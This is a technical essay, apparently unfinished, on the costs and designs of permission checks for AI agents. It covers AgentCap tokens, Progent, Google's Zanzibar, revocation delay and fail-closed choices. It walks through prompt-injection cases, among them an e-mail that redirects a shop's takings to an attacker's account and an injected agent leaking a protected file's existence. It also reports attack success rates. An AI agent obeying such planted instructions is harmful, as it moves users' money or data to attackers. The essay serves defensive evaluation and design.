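# The costs of permission checks in AI agent systems: delay, extra code and the management of grants

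## What a permission check is and what it can cost

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are software that can read a mailbox, query a database, run a command or move money. A permission check runs before such an operation and tests whether a valid permission covers it. Operating system designers have built these checks for ordinary programs since the 1960s. Agents change the problem because a model chooses its next operation partly based on text that strangers wrote in e-mails, web pages and documents.

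Permission checks take time, somebody has to write and maintain them, and they refuse some harmless operations. Engineers have built them in very different ways, including signed tokens for single operations, central databases of permissions, rules inside a programming language, a second model that acts as judge, and a dialog box that asks the user. The burdens differ as much as the designs do, and whether a check is worth having depends on the harm it prevents.

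### How an agent runs a tool

According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the developer first tells the model which operations exist and what inputs each one takes. When the model needs an operation, it outputs a structured request with a tool's name and a set of arguments. The developer's application, not the model, runs the operation and sends the result back with the conversation so far. The model then either answers the user or outputs another request, which repeats the cycle. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle for that company's models. Each call adds at least one round trip between application and model, so a task with many calls is slow even without permission checks.

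The natural place for a permission check is between the request and its execution, when the application has a complete description of the call and nothing has happened yet. But Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and the developer's application usually receives those calls only after they have finished, too late to check them first.

### The vocabulary of permissions

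A capability is an unforgeable reference or token that lets its holder perform specified operations on a specified resource. A grant is a recorded decision that a particular agent may perform particular operations, usually with limits on time, number of uses or arguments. Grants come from a policy, which is a set of written rules, or from a person who decides on the spot. A grant expires automatically at the end of its lifetime, and revocation withdraws it earlier.

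In a deterministic check, ordinary code decides whether to permit an operation, without a language model, so the same call and the same grants always give the same answer. A model judge is a language model that makes this decision. Its answers can vary, and an attacker who can get text into its input may be able to influence them.

Standing authority, also called ambient authority, is permission that an agent holds for a whole session or longer, whatever task it is doing. Agents commonly work this way. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) point out in *AGENTCAP* that an attacker then has no check to break and only has to redirect the agent, which already has permission.

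### From capability lists to the confused deputy

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, in a design for the supervisor program of a computer that many users shared. Henry Levy's chapter *Early Capability Architectures* describes how the design worked. Every process (a running program) had a list of capabilities, each of which named one object, such as a segment of memory, and the process's rights to read, write or execute it. A process referred to an object by its position in the list, so it could not address anything outside the list. A process could also create a subordinate process, which started with an empty list. The parent used an operation called GRANT to copy a capability into that list with the rights it specified, and UNGRANT to delete it. The parent could pass on only what it held itself. MIT students used a system based on this design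 until the mid-1970s. In 1967, a group in Chicago set out to build capabilities into hardware, but it never completed its machine.

The best-known argument for capabilities is Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. The staff had given Tymshare's compiler the right to write files in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the right to write in that directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

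The compiler's code was correct when it was written. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and its own licence for the directory, with no way to specify which one applied to a particular write. This made it a confused deputy. Hardy finds that the obvious patches fail. Checking for the name of the billing file misses other sensitive files, and checking for the directory blocks legitimate requests to write there. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. In the capability solution, the user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and the compiler holds a separate capability for its statistics. Each capability both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it, so a user without a capability for the billing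 file cannot direct output there.

Hardy had feared that capabilities would fill most of the storage, but he reports that his capability-based systems performed excellently and were usually smaller than equivalents built on access lists (lists of who may open each file), because one mechanism replaced several. This is weak evidence, since he gives no measurements and his employer had built such a system. His warning that some systems had the disadvantages of both approaches after adding capabilities to traditional mechanisms deserves more weight. When an agent works through existing mailboxes, banks and databases, its capabilities are nearly always added to traditional mechanisms in this way.

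Hardy's remedy is also harder to apply with a language model, because the model outputs only text. An account number in a proposed call is a name that anyone can write, like the billing file's name. So the surrounding software has to hold the permissions and compare them with what the model has named.

### A payment with and without a check on the call

Prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in material an agent reads, to make the agent act for the attacker. It works because language models have no formal way to distinguish instructions from data (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, *AgentDojo*, 2024).

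Suppose a shop uses a payment assistant that has a tool for changing the bank account that receives the shop's takings. The owner has allowed the assistant to use that tool for the whole session. An e-mail from a supposed customer contains an instruction to switch the account to acct_ATTACKER_999, and the model proposes that call. Under the session-wide permission, the software checks only that the tool is on the assistant's list and that the argument has the right format. The call passes both tests, and the takings go to the attacker. A check on the call itself would also compare the account with those the owner has verified. The owner has verified only acct_MERCHANT_001, so the call fails the check and the tool never runs.

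Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, ran the proposed call both ways in LangChain, a framework for building agents. LangChain's default code changed the account. With his own deterministic check, ScopeGate, in between, nothing happened. The payments were simulated and a fixed malicious request stood in for the model's output, so the test demonstrates what the software does with a bad call and not how often a model produces one. He also read the public code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, of LlamaIndex and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All limit which tools an agent can use; none of them tests the argument values of each call against a policy by default. Developers can add such a test, but they have to do it themselves. (His name for the list of available tools is "capability gating", which has nothing to do with capabilities in Hardy's sense.)

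The protection depends on where the list of verified accounts comes from. Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy derive from a model's output at any stage, because an injection that corrupts the call could otherwise corrupt the list too.

"Confused deputy" now also has a narrower meaning. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term only for an agent that uses its own higher permissions on behalf of a user who lacks them. For example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries, and the agent's account can open the personnel database but the employee's can't. Checking the user's own rights prevents this, but it wouldn't help the shop, because the owner has the right to change the account.

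### AgentDojo and its two measures

Most evidence on whether checks stop attacks, and how they affect ordinary work, comes from test suites. AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, simulates four settings: office work, Slack, travel booking and banking. Each has user tasks, such as paying the bill in a named file, and injection tasks, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker. Each attacked case pairs a user task with an injection task. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 attacked cases. After every run, ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts and mailboxes to see what the agent did. AgentDojo uses code instead of a model for this because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the model.

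Attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's action. Clean utility, which Debenedetti and colleagues call benign utility, is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes with no attack present. Models fail some tasks even without a check, so the loss from a check is the model's clean utility without it minus the same model's clean utility with it. In a set of 97 tasks, each task accounts for about one percentage point, so a loss of two or three points is a difference of two or three tasks.

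Comparisons between papers can mislead because the papers differ in the number of test cases and in what they count as "success". Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao count 949 cases in version 1.2.2, 320 more than before. *agentdojo inspect*, an extension listed in the US government's data catalogue, added office injection tasks that the original suite later adopted. Eight more injection tasks, each run against the 40 office tasks, would produce exactly 320 extra cases. Mellafe Zuvic counts any attempt as a success, even if something stops it, and reports mean rates of 60 per cent for 12 cheaper models and 19 per cent for 15 flagship models. ScopeGate does not change such a rate, because it acts only after the attempt.

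AgentDojo also tests a defence that narrows an agent's standing authority without examining each call. Debenedetti and colleagues had GPT-4o select the tools a task needed before it read any outside material, and then removed the rest. The attack success rate fell to 7.5 per cent, largely because many tasks only read data, while the attacks have to write or send something. In 17 per cent of the cases, the tools needed for the task are also enough for the attack, as when paying a bill requires the same transfer tool as sending money to a thief. Debenedetti and colleagues add that an agent that keeps its context over several tasks is vulnerable to an injected instruction to wait for a task with the right tools, a situation their suite did not cover.

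### Five costs

Permission checks delay a task. They also require extra code for the check itself, the changes to each tool and the policy, and somebody must keep all of it correct. For example, an early version of ScopeGate tested whether each payment exceeded a ceiling. The special value "not a number" passed because that test is false for it. A suite of 48 hostile inputs exposed the mistake.

A legitimate task is blocked when the agent would have completed it had the check not refused a call. In AgentDojo's bill example, the user's request names a file, not a payee. A fixed list of verified payees stops both the transfer to the attacker and the first payment to any new supplier. ScopeGate refused none of ten harmless calls, but a sample that small is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true refusal rate of up to about 26 per cent.

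Human attention is the time people spend reading and deciding on approval requests. Once the software is in place, managing grants means issuing permissions, storing them, revoking them when a job or an employee changes, and keeping records that an auditor can follow.

### A formula for added time

Of these costs, only the delay reduces to a simple formula. For one task, the expected added time is

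n × (c + m·j + h·w)

Here n is the number of tool calls in the task, and c is the time taken by the deterministic check that every call undergoes. A fraction m of the calls go on to a model judge, which takes time j, and a fraction h go to a person, who takes time w to answer. A call that goes to the judge and then to a person counts in both fractions. If the deterministic check settles every call, m and h are zero and the delay is n × c.

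Measured check times range from microseconds to minutes, so one term in the formula is usually much larger than the others. If w is a thousand times j, sending one call in a thousand to a person adds as much delay as sending every call to the judge. Asking the user fewer questions would speed up such a system far more than faster code would. The formula counts the whole time spent waiting for an answer, including time when the user isn't reading the request. A request that takes two seconds to read can add an hour of delay if the user is at lunch.

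The formula assumes that calls run one after another. OpenAI's models can request several calls in a single turn, and if the application checks them in parallel, the batch waits only for the slowest check and the sum overstates the delay. The formula understates the delay when the model tries another route after a refusal, because each new attempt raises n and adds a round trip to the model that the formula leaves out. Any set-up at the start of a session, such as obtaining a token, adds a further one-time delay. The result is also an average over many tasks. A task in which one call needs an absent owner's approval waits the full w, however small h is.

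## A signed token for every tool call: AgentCap

AgentCap, which Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao built at Virginia Tech, replaces an agent's standing authority with a separate capability for each operation. When the model proposes a bank transfer, for example, a policy engine outside the model decides whether to issue a token for it, and a gateway in front of the transfer tool blocks any call that lacks a valid one. The check is deterministic and very fast. The bigger drawbacks are that somebody has to write the rules beforehand and that those rules block some legitimate tasks.

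### One transfer, from request to record

Suppose a customer asks a banking assistant to pay her rent and types her landlord's account number into the request. The model first requests her balance, which needs its own token. It then proposes a call to send_money with the landlord's account as recipient. It must also declare an intent from a short list that the policy allows. For send_money, the sample banking policy lists pay_bill and send_payment.

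A piece of software called a wrapper intercepts the call and passes it to the policy engine, which issues a token only if seven conditions hold:

1. AgentCap has not sandboxed the agent, meaning cut it off after suspicious behaviour.
2. The policy's catalogue contains the requested capability.
3. Every protected argument comes from an acceptable source. For send_money, the protected argument is the recipient.
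4. The policy permits the declared intent for this capability.
5. The agent's trust score, a number from 0 to 1, reaches the required threshold, here 0.8.
6. The agent already holds valid tokens for all prerequisites in the same session. A transfer requires get_balance.
7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination with capabilities the agent already holds in that session.

The check on sources stops a redirected transfer. AgentCap records which values the agent has received and where each came from. It trusts the customer's request and application fields that the policy's author has marked as trusted, but not free text that the agent retrieves. The landlord's account number appears in the request, so it passes. If a transaction record contains a planted instruction to pay an attacker, the attacker's account number appears only in untrusted text, and the engine denies the token.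 Checking the declared intent wouldn't stop this transfer, because the model supplies the intent and a manipulated model can still declare pay_bill.

A harder case is the AgentDojo task in which the user names a file containing a bill but doesn't name the payee. If the policy's author marks file contents as untrusted, the engine refuses to pay the bill, but if the author marks them as trusted, anyone who can alter the file can choose the payee.

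When all seven conditions hold, the engine creates a token that names the agent, session, action, resource and declared intent. The token also contains the trust score, its issue and expiry times, the number of calls it covers, the prerequisites and exclusion groups, and a reference to an audit record. A send_money token lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. It doesn't include the recipient or the amount, so AgentCap relies on the wrapper to forward the same call that the engine examined.

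The engine signs the token with Ed25519, a common digital signature method. Changing any field invalidates the signature, which the gateway can verify without contacting the engine. The gateway then checks that the token hasn't expired or been revoked, that it has calls left, and that the agent, action and resource match. Revocations and call counts change after signing, so the gateway needs current data on them, which is easy to keep on one machine but harder across many.

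AgentCap creates audit records for both approvals and refusals in the same branch of code as the decision, so a programmer can't omit the record by forgetting a separate logging call. An auditor can use the reference in the signed token to trace an executed transfer back to the decision that allowed it.

A refusal also lowers the agent's trust score. By default, an agent starts at 0.8, each refusal multiplies the score by 0.7, and each normal outcome raises it by one per cent of its distance from 1. A single refusal therefore leaves the agent at 0.56, too low for send_money, and it needs 79 normal outcomes to get back to 0.8. A model that forgot to ask for the balance first could be unable to send money for a long time. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried 23 combinations of these settings and report that the legitimate request succeeded in every trial. But one trial started from a trust score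 of 0.6, so that request must have had a lower threshold than send_money does.

### Passing a token to another agent

Some systems divide a task between a supervisor agent and several workers. An AgentCap token holder can give a worker a child token in the same session if the policy allows that pair of agent types. With a for action, r for resource, b for call budget, e for expiry, d for the number of further hand-overs allowed, and a prime for the child token, the rule is

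a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

A supervisor whose token covers five look-ups until noon can give a worker three look-ups until 11:55, but it cannot give six look-ups or extend the deadline to one o'clock. Because d falls at every hand-over, every chain of delegation eventually ends. Each delegating agent signs its own step, and the gateway verifies the signatures, limits and revocation status back to the engine's original token. Revoking that token also disables every token derived from it.

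In Dennis and Van Horn's 1966 design, a parent process could likewise pass on only what it held. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (Sidik, Levi and Kimhi, 2026) applies this principle to a system that splits an overloaded agent in two while it runs. Each new agent's tools must be a subset of the old agent's. AgentCap's version is less flexible because the resource has to stay the same, so a supervisor with a token for transfers cannot narrow it to transfers to one account.

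### Fifteen milliseconds for a hundred calls

Over 10,000 iterations, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao measured a median of 66.9 microseconds (millionths of a second) to issue a token and 79.9 to verify it. Together these add 146.8 microseconds per call, the c in the formula for added time, so n × c for a task with 100 calls is 14.7 milliseconds. A three-level delegation chain took 151.4 microseconds. If every call also includes one, the total rises to 29.8 milliseconds.

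According to Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, a single call to a language model takes from 100 milliseconds to several seconds. A task with 100 tool calls therefore spends at least ten seconds on the model, and AgentCap's basic check adds about 0.15 per cent to that. Chinaei's own deterministic check, ARM, does more work per call because it traces each argument back to the earlier tool results it came from. It still took a median of less than a millisecond over 100 runs on an Apple M4 Pro, though he warns against extending the figure beyond sessions with tens of calls.

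These microbenchmarks time code in isolation, so they leave out network delay between agent, engine and gateway, and the queue that forms when many agents share one engine. They also leave out the extra text about intents that the model has to read and the additional model call after a refusal. A median doesn't show the slowest cases. A step that finishes in 66.9 microseconds almost certainly doesn't wait for a database to store the audit record.

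### The same kind of check inside a product

Xi (2026), in *Persona—Execution Separation*, timed one design in a small test program and in a pilot product for financial institutions. The design lets staff freely edit an agent's tone and instructions, but sends its governed work through an access check, a filter for confidential content and an audit write. In the test program, which kept everything in memory, these steps took 0.18 to 0.22 milliseconds for a whole task. In the product they took 69.4 milliseconds for a fixed reporting workflow and 41.0 for a more open task, roughly 200 to 400 times as long.

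The product had a real content filter and stored its audit records in a database. Each audit write took 6.3 to 8.9 milliseconds, compared with about 0.05 in memory, and each pass through the filter took about 3.7. The reporting workflow averaged 13 filter passes and two audit writes per task, so the filter took more time in total. AgentCap creates a record for every decision, so with a database like Xi's, audit writes alone would take 0.6 to 0.9 seconds for 100 calls, over 40 times the 14.7 milliseconds in the microbenchmark.

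Even so, Xi's checks took only about 0.1 per cent of the product's total time, because a task lasted close to a minute. That share excludes the wait for a person's approval. In these tests the wait was 1.0 to 1.2 seconds per task, already much longer than all the automatic steps together.

A system can also write the audit record after it returns its decision. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a check that does this, the Open Agent Passport, which Uchibeke's company runs as a cloud service. The user doesn't wait for the audit write, which takes about 9 milliseconds, but a crash before the write could leave an executed payment without a record. Not counting the network trip from the agent, the check still takes a median of 53 milliseconds: about 20 to look up the agent's permissions, 15 to evaluate the rules, 10 to sign the decision and 8 to handle the web request.

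Running the Open Agent Passport locally was slower than running it in the cloud, at 174 milliseconds per call, because it required a separate Python process. Over 100 calls in sequence, the delay adds up to 5.3 seconds in the cloud and 17.4 seconds locally. Cryptography can't explain why the Passport is slower than AgentCap, since both systems sign with Ed25519 and AgentCap's entire issuing step takes 0.07 milliseconds. A deterministic check can take microseconds or a noticeable fraction of a second, depending mostly on where the code runs and what it has to fetch and store.

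### Writing the policy

All the limits on the rent payment come from one block in AgentCap's policy language, the grant for send_money. It specifies the action, the resource, the permitted intents, the trust threshold, the prerequisites, the lifetime, the call budget, the exclusion group and the protected argument. A grant can also specify which fields of a tool's output to trust. Someone has to write all this for every tool, along with the blocks that define forbidden combinations, who may delegate to whom, and what AgentCap revokes when trust falls.

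For the AgentDojo tests, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote a catalogue for each of the four domains from the tool definitions and the descriptions of the user tasks, and froze it before the runs. Using the task descriptions probably made the results better than they would be in practice, because a bank writing a policy doesn't have a list of everything its customers will ask for.

The rules also interact. A policy with eight capabilities has 28 pairs that might conflict or be dangerous together, one with 11 has 55, and one with 50 would have 1,225. AgentCap therefore includes an analyser that checks the whole policy before deployment. In a customer-service policy with eight capabilities, the analyser showed that no agent could ever obtain delete_customer. Each rule could look sensible by itself, but the prerequisite rule required a combination of permissions that the exclusion rule made impossible.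 Without the analyser, the mistake would have shown up as a refusal of every deletion, even legitimate ones. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao corrected a similar pattern in the banking policy, and the analyser then confirmed that the policy's six declared workflows could all run.

The analyser also looks for rules that allow too much, such as a combination that lets an agent read sensitive data and send it outside. But it can only compare the rules with each other and with the declared workflows. If whoever writes the policy marks a field as trusted when attackers can write to it, the policy is wrong but the analyser finds no inconsistency. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge that none of their tools can compensate for this mistake.

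Other research has the same gap. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, found that every enforcement paper it covered assumed a correct policy. None examined what happens when a policy author in a hurry grants too much because a narrower rule is more work. *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends that policy authors test their rules against scenarios written by other people, and insert deliberate errors to see whether the tests catch them. This is sensible advice, but the testing adds to the work of writing a policy.

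In a public contest run by Uchibeke's company, the success of attacks depended heavily on the policy. Participants tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorised transfers. They succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts under a permissive policy and in none of 879 under a restrictive one, with the same model and checking software. However, Uchibeke describes the restrictive policy as having no capabilities and a limit of zero dollars. Such a policy would also block every legitimate payment, so the result doesn't show whether a usable policy would have stopped the attacks.

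### Progent: a model writes the policy

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads the user's task and writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. Ordinary code then checks every call against the rules and blocks any call they don't allow.

The rules often have to change during a task because the agent learns new things. After each tool call, a model first decides whether an update might be needed, without seeing the tool's result. If so, a model reads the result and proposes new rules. An injection in the result could corrupt the proposal, so Progent checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones would not. It does this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. If the new rules allow no additional calls, Progent applies the update automatically. Otherwise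 the update needs approval. For example, restricting Slack messages to the user's own account is automatic, but adding permission to send e-mail needs approval. In AgentDojo, 6 per cent of updates needed approval.

Progent's protection depends on how well a model writes the rules. The solver guarantees only that permissions never grow without approval. It can't check whether the initial rules were too broad or whether the person approving an expansion understood it.

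In their main AgentDojo test, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. The attack success rate with GPT-4o still fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. Since nothing the solver flagged was refused, this is evidence that the model wrote good rules, but not that the solver protected anyone. With the initial rules and no updates, the rate was 2.5 per cent. When a security-conscious person reviewed the rules and each expansion, it was zero.

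Models have done worse at writing access rules for organisations. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports that a model working in a single attempt got 62.5 per cent of prohibitions wrong in Rego, a policy language, and left out the ownership condition in 60 per cent of the policies that needed one. A typical error is to turn "the assigned nurse" into any nurse. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) describes similar errors but notes that policies written by people are hard to get right too. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) says the same of Progent's manual rules, and warns that hostile text in a tool's result may loosen the policy during an update. Progent's rules for a single task are simpler than a hospital's, which may explain why they worked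 better.

Progent saves the work of writing a policy for each task, but it needs one or two extra model calls after each tool call. If each model call takes a second, the extra calls add 100 to 200 seconds over 100 tool calls. AgentCap's check added 15 milliseconds.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, a suite of 1,054 attack cases. They also built 51 clean tasks from InjecAgent. In the table, the value before each arrow is for the agent without AgentCap, and the value after it is for the same agent with AgentCap.

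| Suite and model | Attack success rate (%) | User task completed under attack (%) | Net loss of clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63 → 5.09 | 73.61 → 74.88 | 3 of 97 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23 → 0.00 | 75.68 → 75.04 | 7 of 97 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24 → 8.63 | 74.10 → 62.24 | 6 of 51 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95 → 0.00 | 72.96 → 65.37 | 3 of 51 |

AgentCap prevented most attacks in every row but also blocked some legitimate work. A clean task can fail because the model skipped a prerequisite or took a protected argument from an untrusted source. Whether seven failed tasks in 97 are acceptable depends on how often attacks occur and how much damage each one does.

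Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each condition only once, using GPT-5.4's default random sampling, so a second run would probably give somewhat different numbers. A loss of three tasks could easily be chance. There is also reason for caution about the zeros, because neither suite includes attacks designed to defeat AgentCap.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also ran Progent on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 66 of the 97 clean tasks and AgentCap completed 76. Progent's rules often allowed only the argument values that the model had anticipated from the task, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also report a lower attack success rate for AgentCap. They restored two travel attacks in which planted text steers the agent towards a different but genuine hotel. Shi and colleagues had left these out, arguing that an attacker who controls the hotel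 information could simply change it. People prepared AgentCap's policies with the task descriptions in front of them, while a model wrote Progent's at run time, so some of AgentCap's lead is the result of human work.

The number of attacked cases is also in doubt. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao say that both systems faced the same 949, but no whole number out of 949 comes to 5.09 per cent. All the AgentDojo percentages in the table correspond to whole numbers out of 629, the size of the original suite, and 5.09 per cent is 32 cases. Progent's rate of completed user tasks under attack, 59.64 per cent, fits 566 out of 949 but no whole number out of 629. The two systems may therefore have faced different sets of attacks. The clean-task comparison doesn't have this problem, because both systems' figures fit a total of 97 tasks.

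The attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o were of three kinds. Some targeted only the text of the agent's answer, which a check on tool calls doesn't cover. Others used arguments that the policy didn't protect, such as the amount in the sample grant for send_money, which protects only the recipient. In the rest, the attacker's value arrived through a field that the policy's author had failed to label. GPT-5.4 ran under the same frozen policies, with the same gaps, so its score of zero is partly due to the model.

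Refusals can leak information as well. AgentCap gives the agent the reason for each refusal so that the agent can find a permitted way to finish the task. Chinaei describes an injected agent that tries to read a protected password file, is refused, and then e-mails the attacker that the file exists. A check that only tracks data from one call to the next misses this leak, because no protected data has left the file. ARM counters this by treating the next call after any refusal as possibly influenced by it. Chinaei concedes that this can block harmless calls, which could include a corrected payment made right after a refused one.

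## One central store of permissions: Google's Zanzibar and today's policy gateways

AgentCap's gateway needs current data to detect revoked tokens. When many machines run checks and many people change permissions, that data has to be somewhere all of them can reach. One solution is to keep every permission in a central store and look it up at each check. A change then takes effect without anyone tracking down tokens, but every check depends on a database that may be far away, slightly out of date or down.

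The best-documented central store of permissions is Zanzibar, which Google built to manage permissions for people, not AI agents. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google Drive, YouTube, Calendar and other services use the system to decide who may see or change what. Smaller organisations can use the same design through OpenFGA, an open-source project that explains its basis in Google's system in *What is Google Zanzibar?*.

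### Relation tuples and nested groups

Zanzibar stores each permission as a relation tuple, a short record with three parts:

object#relation@user

For example, doc:readme#owner@10 means that user 10 owns the document "readme". A group can take the user's place, and groups can contain other groups. Suppose that engineers may view the document, that the engineering group includes a backend team, and that user 12 is on that team. The store then holds three tuples:

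- doc:readme#viewer@group:eng#member
- group:eng#member@group:backend#member
- group:backend#member@12

When user 12 tries to open the document, Zanzibar first looks for a tuple that names user 12 as a viewer and finds none. Another tuple makes members of eng viewers, so Zanzibar looks for user 12 in eng. User 12 isn't listed there directly, but the backend team is, and the third tuple puts user 12 on that team, so the check succeeds. In general, a user passes if a tuple names either the user or a group the user belongs to, directly or through other groups.

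Deleting the third tuple removes all the access user 12 had through the backend team. If the company had issued a separate token for each document, it would have to find and revoke every one. Zanzibar can also list everyone who has access to an object, including through groups, which helps auditors.

Each service adds rules in a configuration file, and the median file is about 500 lines long. A rule can make every editor a viewer too, for instance, or let a document inherit the viewers of its folder, so a check may have to follow several branches. Zanzibar evaluates the branches in parallel and cancels the rest once one of them settles the answer. This is still slow for deeply nested groups, so Google maintains an index called Leopard, which stores group nesting computed in advance. The index makes checks faster, but changes take more work because adding or deleting one tuple can produce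 tens of thousands of index updates.

An AI agent could take the user's place in a tuple. A tuple can record that an agent may pay from an account, but it has no field for an amount, so a rule that each payment must stay below $500 has to be written in a policy language.

### Old permissions and new content

Google keeps copies of the tuples in more than 30 locations so that most checks can use a nearby one. The copies lag slightly behind the latest changes. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a document's readers and then asks Charlie to add new material. If a check uses a copy from before the removal, Bob can read what Charlie added. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem. It can also arise when a check applies two permission changes in the wrong order. If Alice removes Bob from a folder and Charlie then moves documents into it, Bob can read them if a check includes the move but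 not the removal.

Reading the newest data for every check would prevent this, but it would require slow round trips between regions. Zanzibar uses consistency tokens instead, which Google calls zookies. A zookie contains a time and gives its holder no permission. The procedure has three steps:

1. When Charlie saves his changes, the application asks Zanzibar whether he may. Zanzibar checks the latest data and returns a zookie with the current time.
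2. The application stores the zookie with the new version of the document.
3. When Bob tries to open that version, the application sends the zookie along, and Zanzibar has to use permission data at least as recent as the time in it.

Alice removed Bob before Charlie's save, so any data recent enough for the check includes the removal. This works because Spanner, the underlying database, gives changes timestamps that match the order in which they happened.

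Bob may still be able to open the old version for a short while, which does little harm because he could have read it before. But an unauthorized payment does harm as soon as it goes through. When a user wants to change content, as Charlie did, Zanzibar checks the latest permission data. An agent that sends money or deletes files would need the same kind of check, which can be slower.

### Speed and availability at Google

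Zanzibar held more than two trillion tuples when Pang and colleagues described it, and over 10,000 servers answered more than 10 million queries a second. Checks peaked at about 4.2 million a second. The table gives average response times over a week in December 2018. In the table, 95 out of 100 requests finished within the 95th-percentile time.

| Request | Median (ms) | 95th percentile (ms) | 99th percentile (ms) |
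|---|---|---|---|
| Check with a zookie more than 10 seconds old | 3.0 | 9.5 | 15.0 |
| Check with a zookie less than 10 seconds old | 2.9 | 60.0 | 76.3 |
| Change to a permission | 127 | 233 | 401 |

Pang and colleagues measured these times on Google's servers under live traffic, so the results exclude the time spent travelling between the application and Zanzibar. Their claim of a 95th percentile below 10 milliseconds holds for the weekly average, but the figure rose to about 11 at the busiest time. Checks that need very recent data often have to contact another region, which explains the 60 milliseconds. Google runs about one of these for every hundred checks that can use older data.

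A check that takes 3 milliseconds adds 0.3 seconds to a task with 100 calls. AgentCap's local check added 0.015 seconds. Even if every call needed very recent data, only about five of the 100 checks would take 60 milliseconds or longer. The model itself takes at least ten seconds on such a task, so speed is not a strong argument against a central store.

Zanzibar reuses a cached answer only for checks at the same point in time, and it rounds those times up to one or ten seconds so that more checks can share an answer. Even so, the servers that work out the answers find only 10 per cent of them in their caches. Another 12 per cent of requests avoid duplicate work by waiting for an identical check already in progress. These measures mainly prevent a surge of requests about the same group from overwhelming a single server. A company running thousands of copies of one agent under one role would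 create such a surge. The company could save more lookups by reusing each answer for an hour, but a revocation might then go unnoticed for an hour.

Zanzibar's availability stayed above 99.999 per cent for three years, or less than two minutes of worldwide downtime per quarter. The definition is generous, because an answer counts as successful if it arrives within 5 seconds, or within 15 when the check needs very recent data. A company with a permission database on two servers would probably have more downtime.

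### How long a revoked permission keeps working

A self-contained token carries its permission with it, so the gateway needs no lookup. If the gateway has no list of revoked tokens, the token remains usable until it expires. Suppose an agent makes a call every five seconds and renews its token whenever the old one expires, and each renewal requires a check of the central store. If the agent's owner notices an attack and revokes its permission, the agent can still make calls until its current token expires.

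| | Lookup at every call | 30-second token | One-hour token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest delay before revocation takes effect | almost none | 30 seconds | 1 hour |
| Average delay | almost none | 15 seconds | 30 minutes |
| Most calls the agent can still make | 1 already under way | 6 | 720 |
| Lookups per agent per hour | 720 | 120 | 1 |

The averages assume the revocation comes at a random moment in the token's life. The first column assumes the lookup reads current data. If it reads one of Zanzibar's nearby copies instead, a revocation could take some seconds to appear unless the application requests newer data.

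At 3 milliseconds each, 720 lookups take about 2.2 seconds per hour. A one-hour token saves nearly all of that time, but an attacker could use it to make another 720 calls. For an agent that moves money, the risk outweighs the time saved. Long lifetimes make more sense when the store can't handle the load. 100,000 such agents would need 20,000 lookups a second if they checked every call, 3,333 with 30-second tokens and 28 with one-hour tokens. Limiting the number of calls per token also reduces the risk, and AgentCap's tokens for transfers allow just one.

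Revoking one permission may leave others in place. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software that checks agents' tool calls, doesn't track the passwords and tokens an agent holds. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* gives the example of an agent that receives an e-mail token for one task and still has it during the next task, which doesn't involve e-mail. An attacker who takes over the agent during the second task also gets access to e-mail.

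### When the store does not answer

When a permission check gets no answer, a system that fails open allows the operation, and one that fails closed refuses it. If the permission store is down for ten minutes, a payment assistant that fails closed pays nobody, including suppliers with urgent invoices. One that fails open makes every proposed payment, including any that a prompt injection has redirected.

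Microsoft chose to fail closed, which means denying access when a permission check produces an error. *ADR 0013* (2026), Microsoft's record of the decision, argues that otherwise an attacker who could cause errors, for instance with malformed input or by exhausting the server's resources, could get past every check. Google's services would also have to deny access if Zanzibar did not answer, which is one reason Google put so much work into availability. I would not apply the same rule to every operation, though.

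 Looking up a public web page during an outage does little harm, so an operator could let such calls through and still refuse payments.

Longer token lifetimes delay revocation, but they also keep more agents working when the store goes down. With 30-second tokens, every agent stops within half a minute of the start of an outage. With one-hour tokens whose expiry times are spread evenly, a ten-minute outage stops only about one agent in six.

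A system can also fail open through a simple oversight. Microsoft's toolkit refuses operations when an error occurs, but it allows everything by default if a developer forgets to load any policies. The dashboard still shows the agent as "governed". Microsoft recommends a strict mode for production, which allows only operations that a rule explicitly permits.

### Gateways between agents and tools

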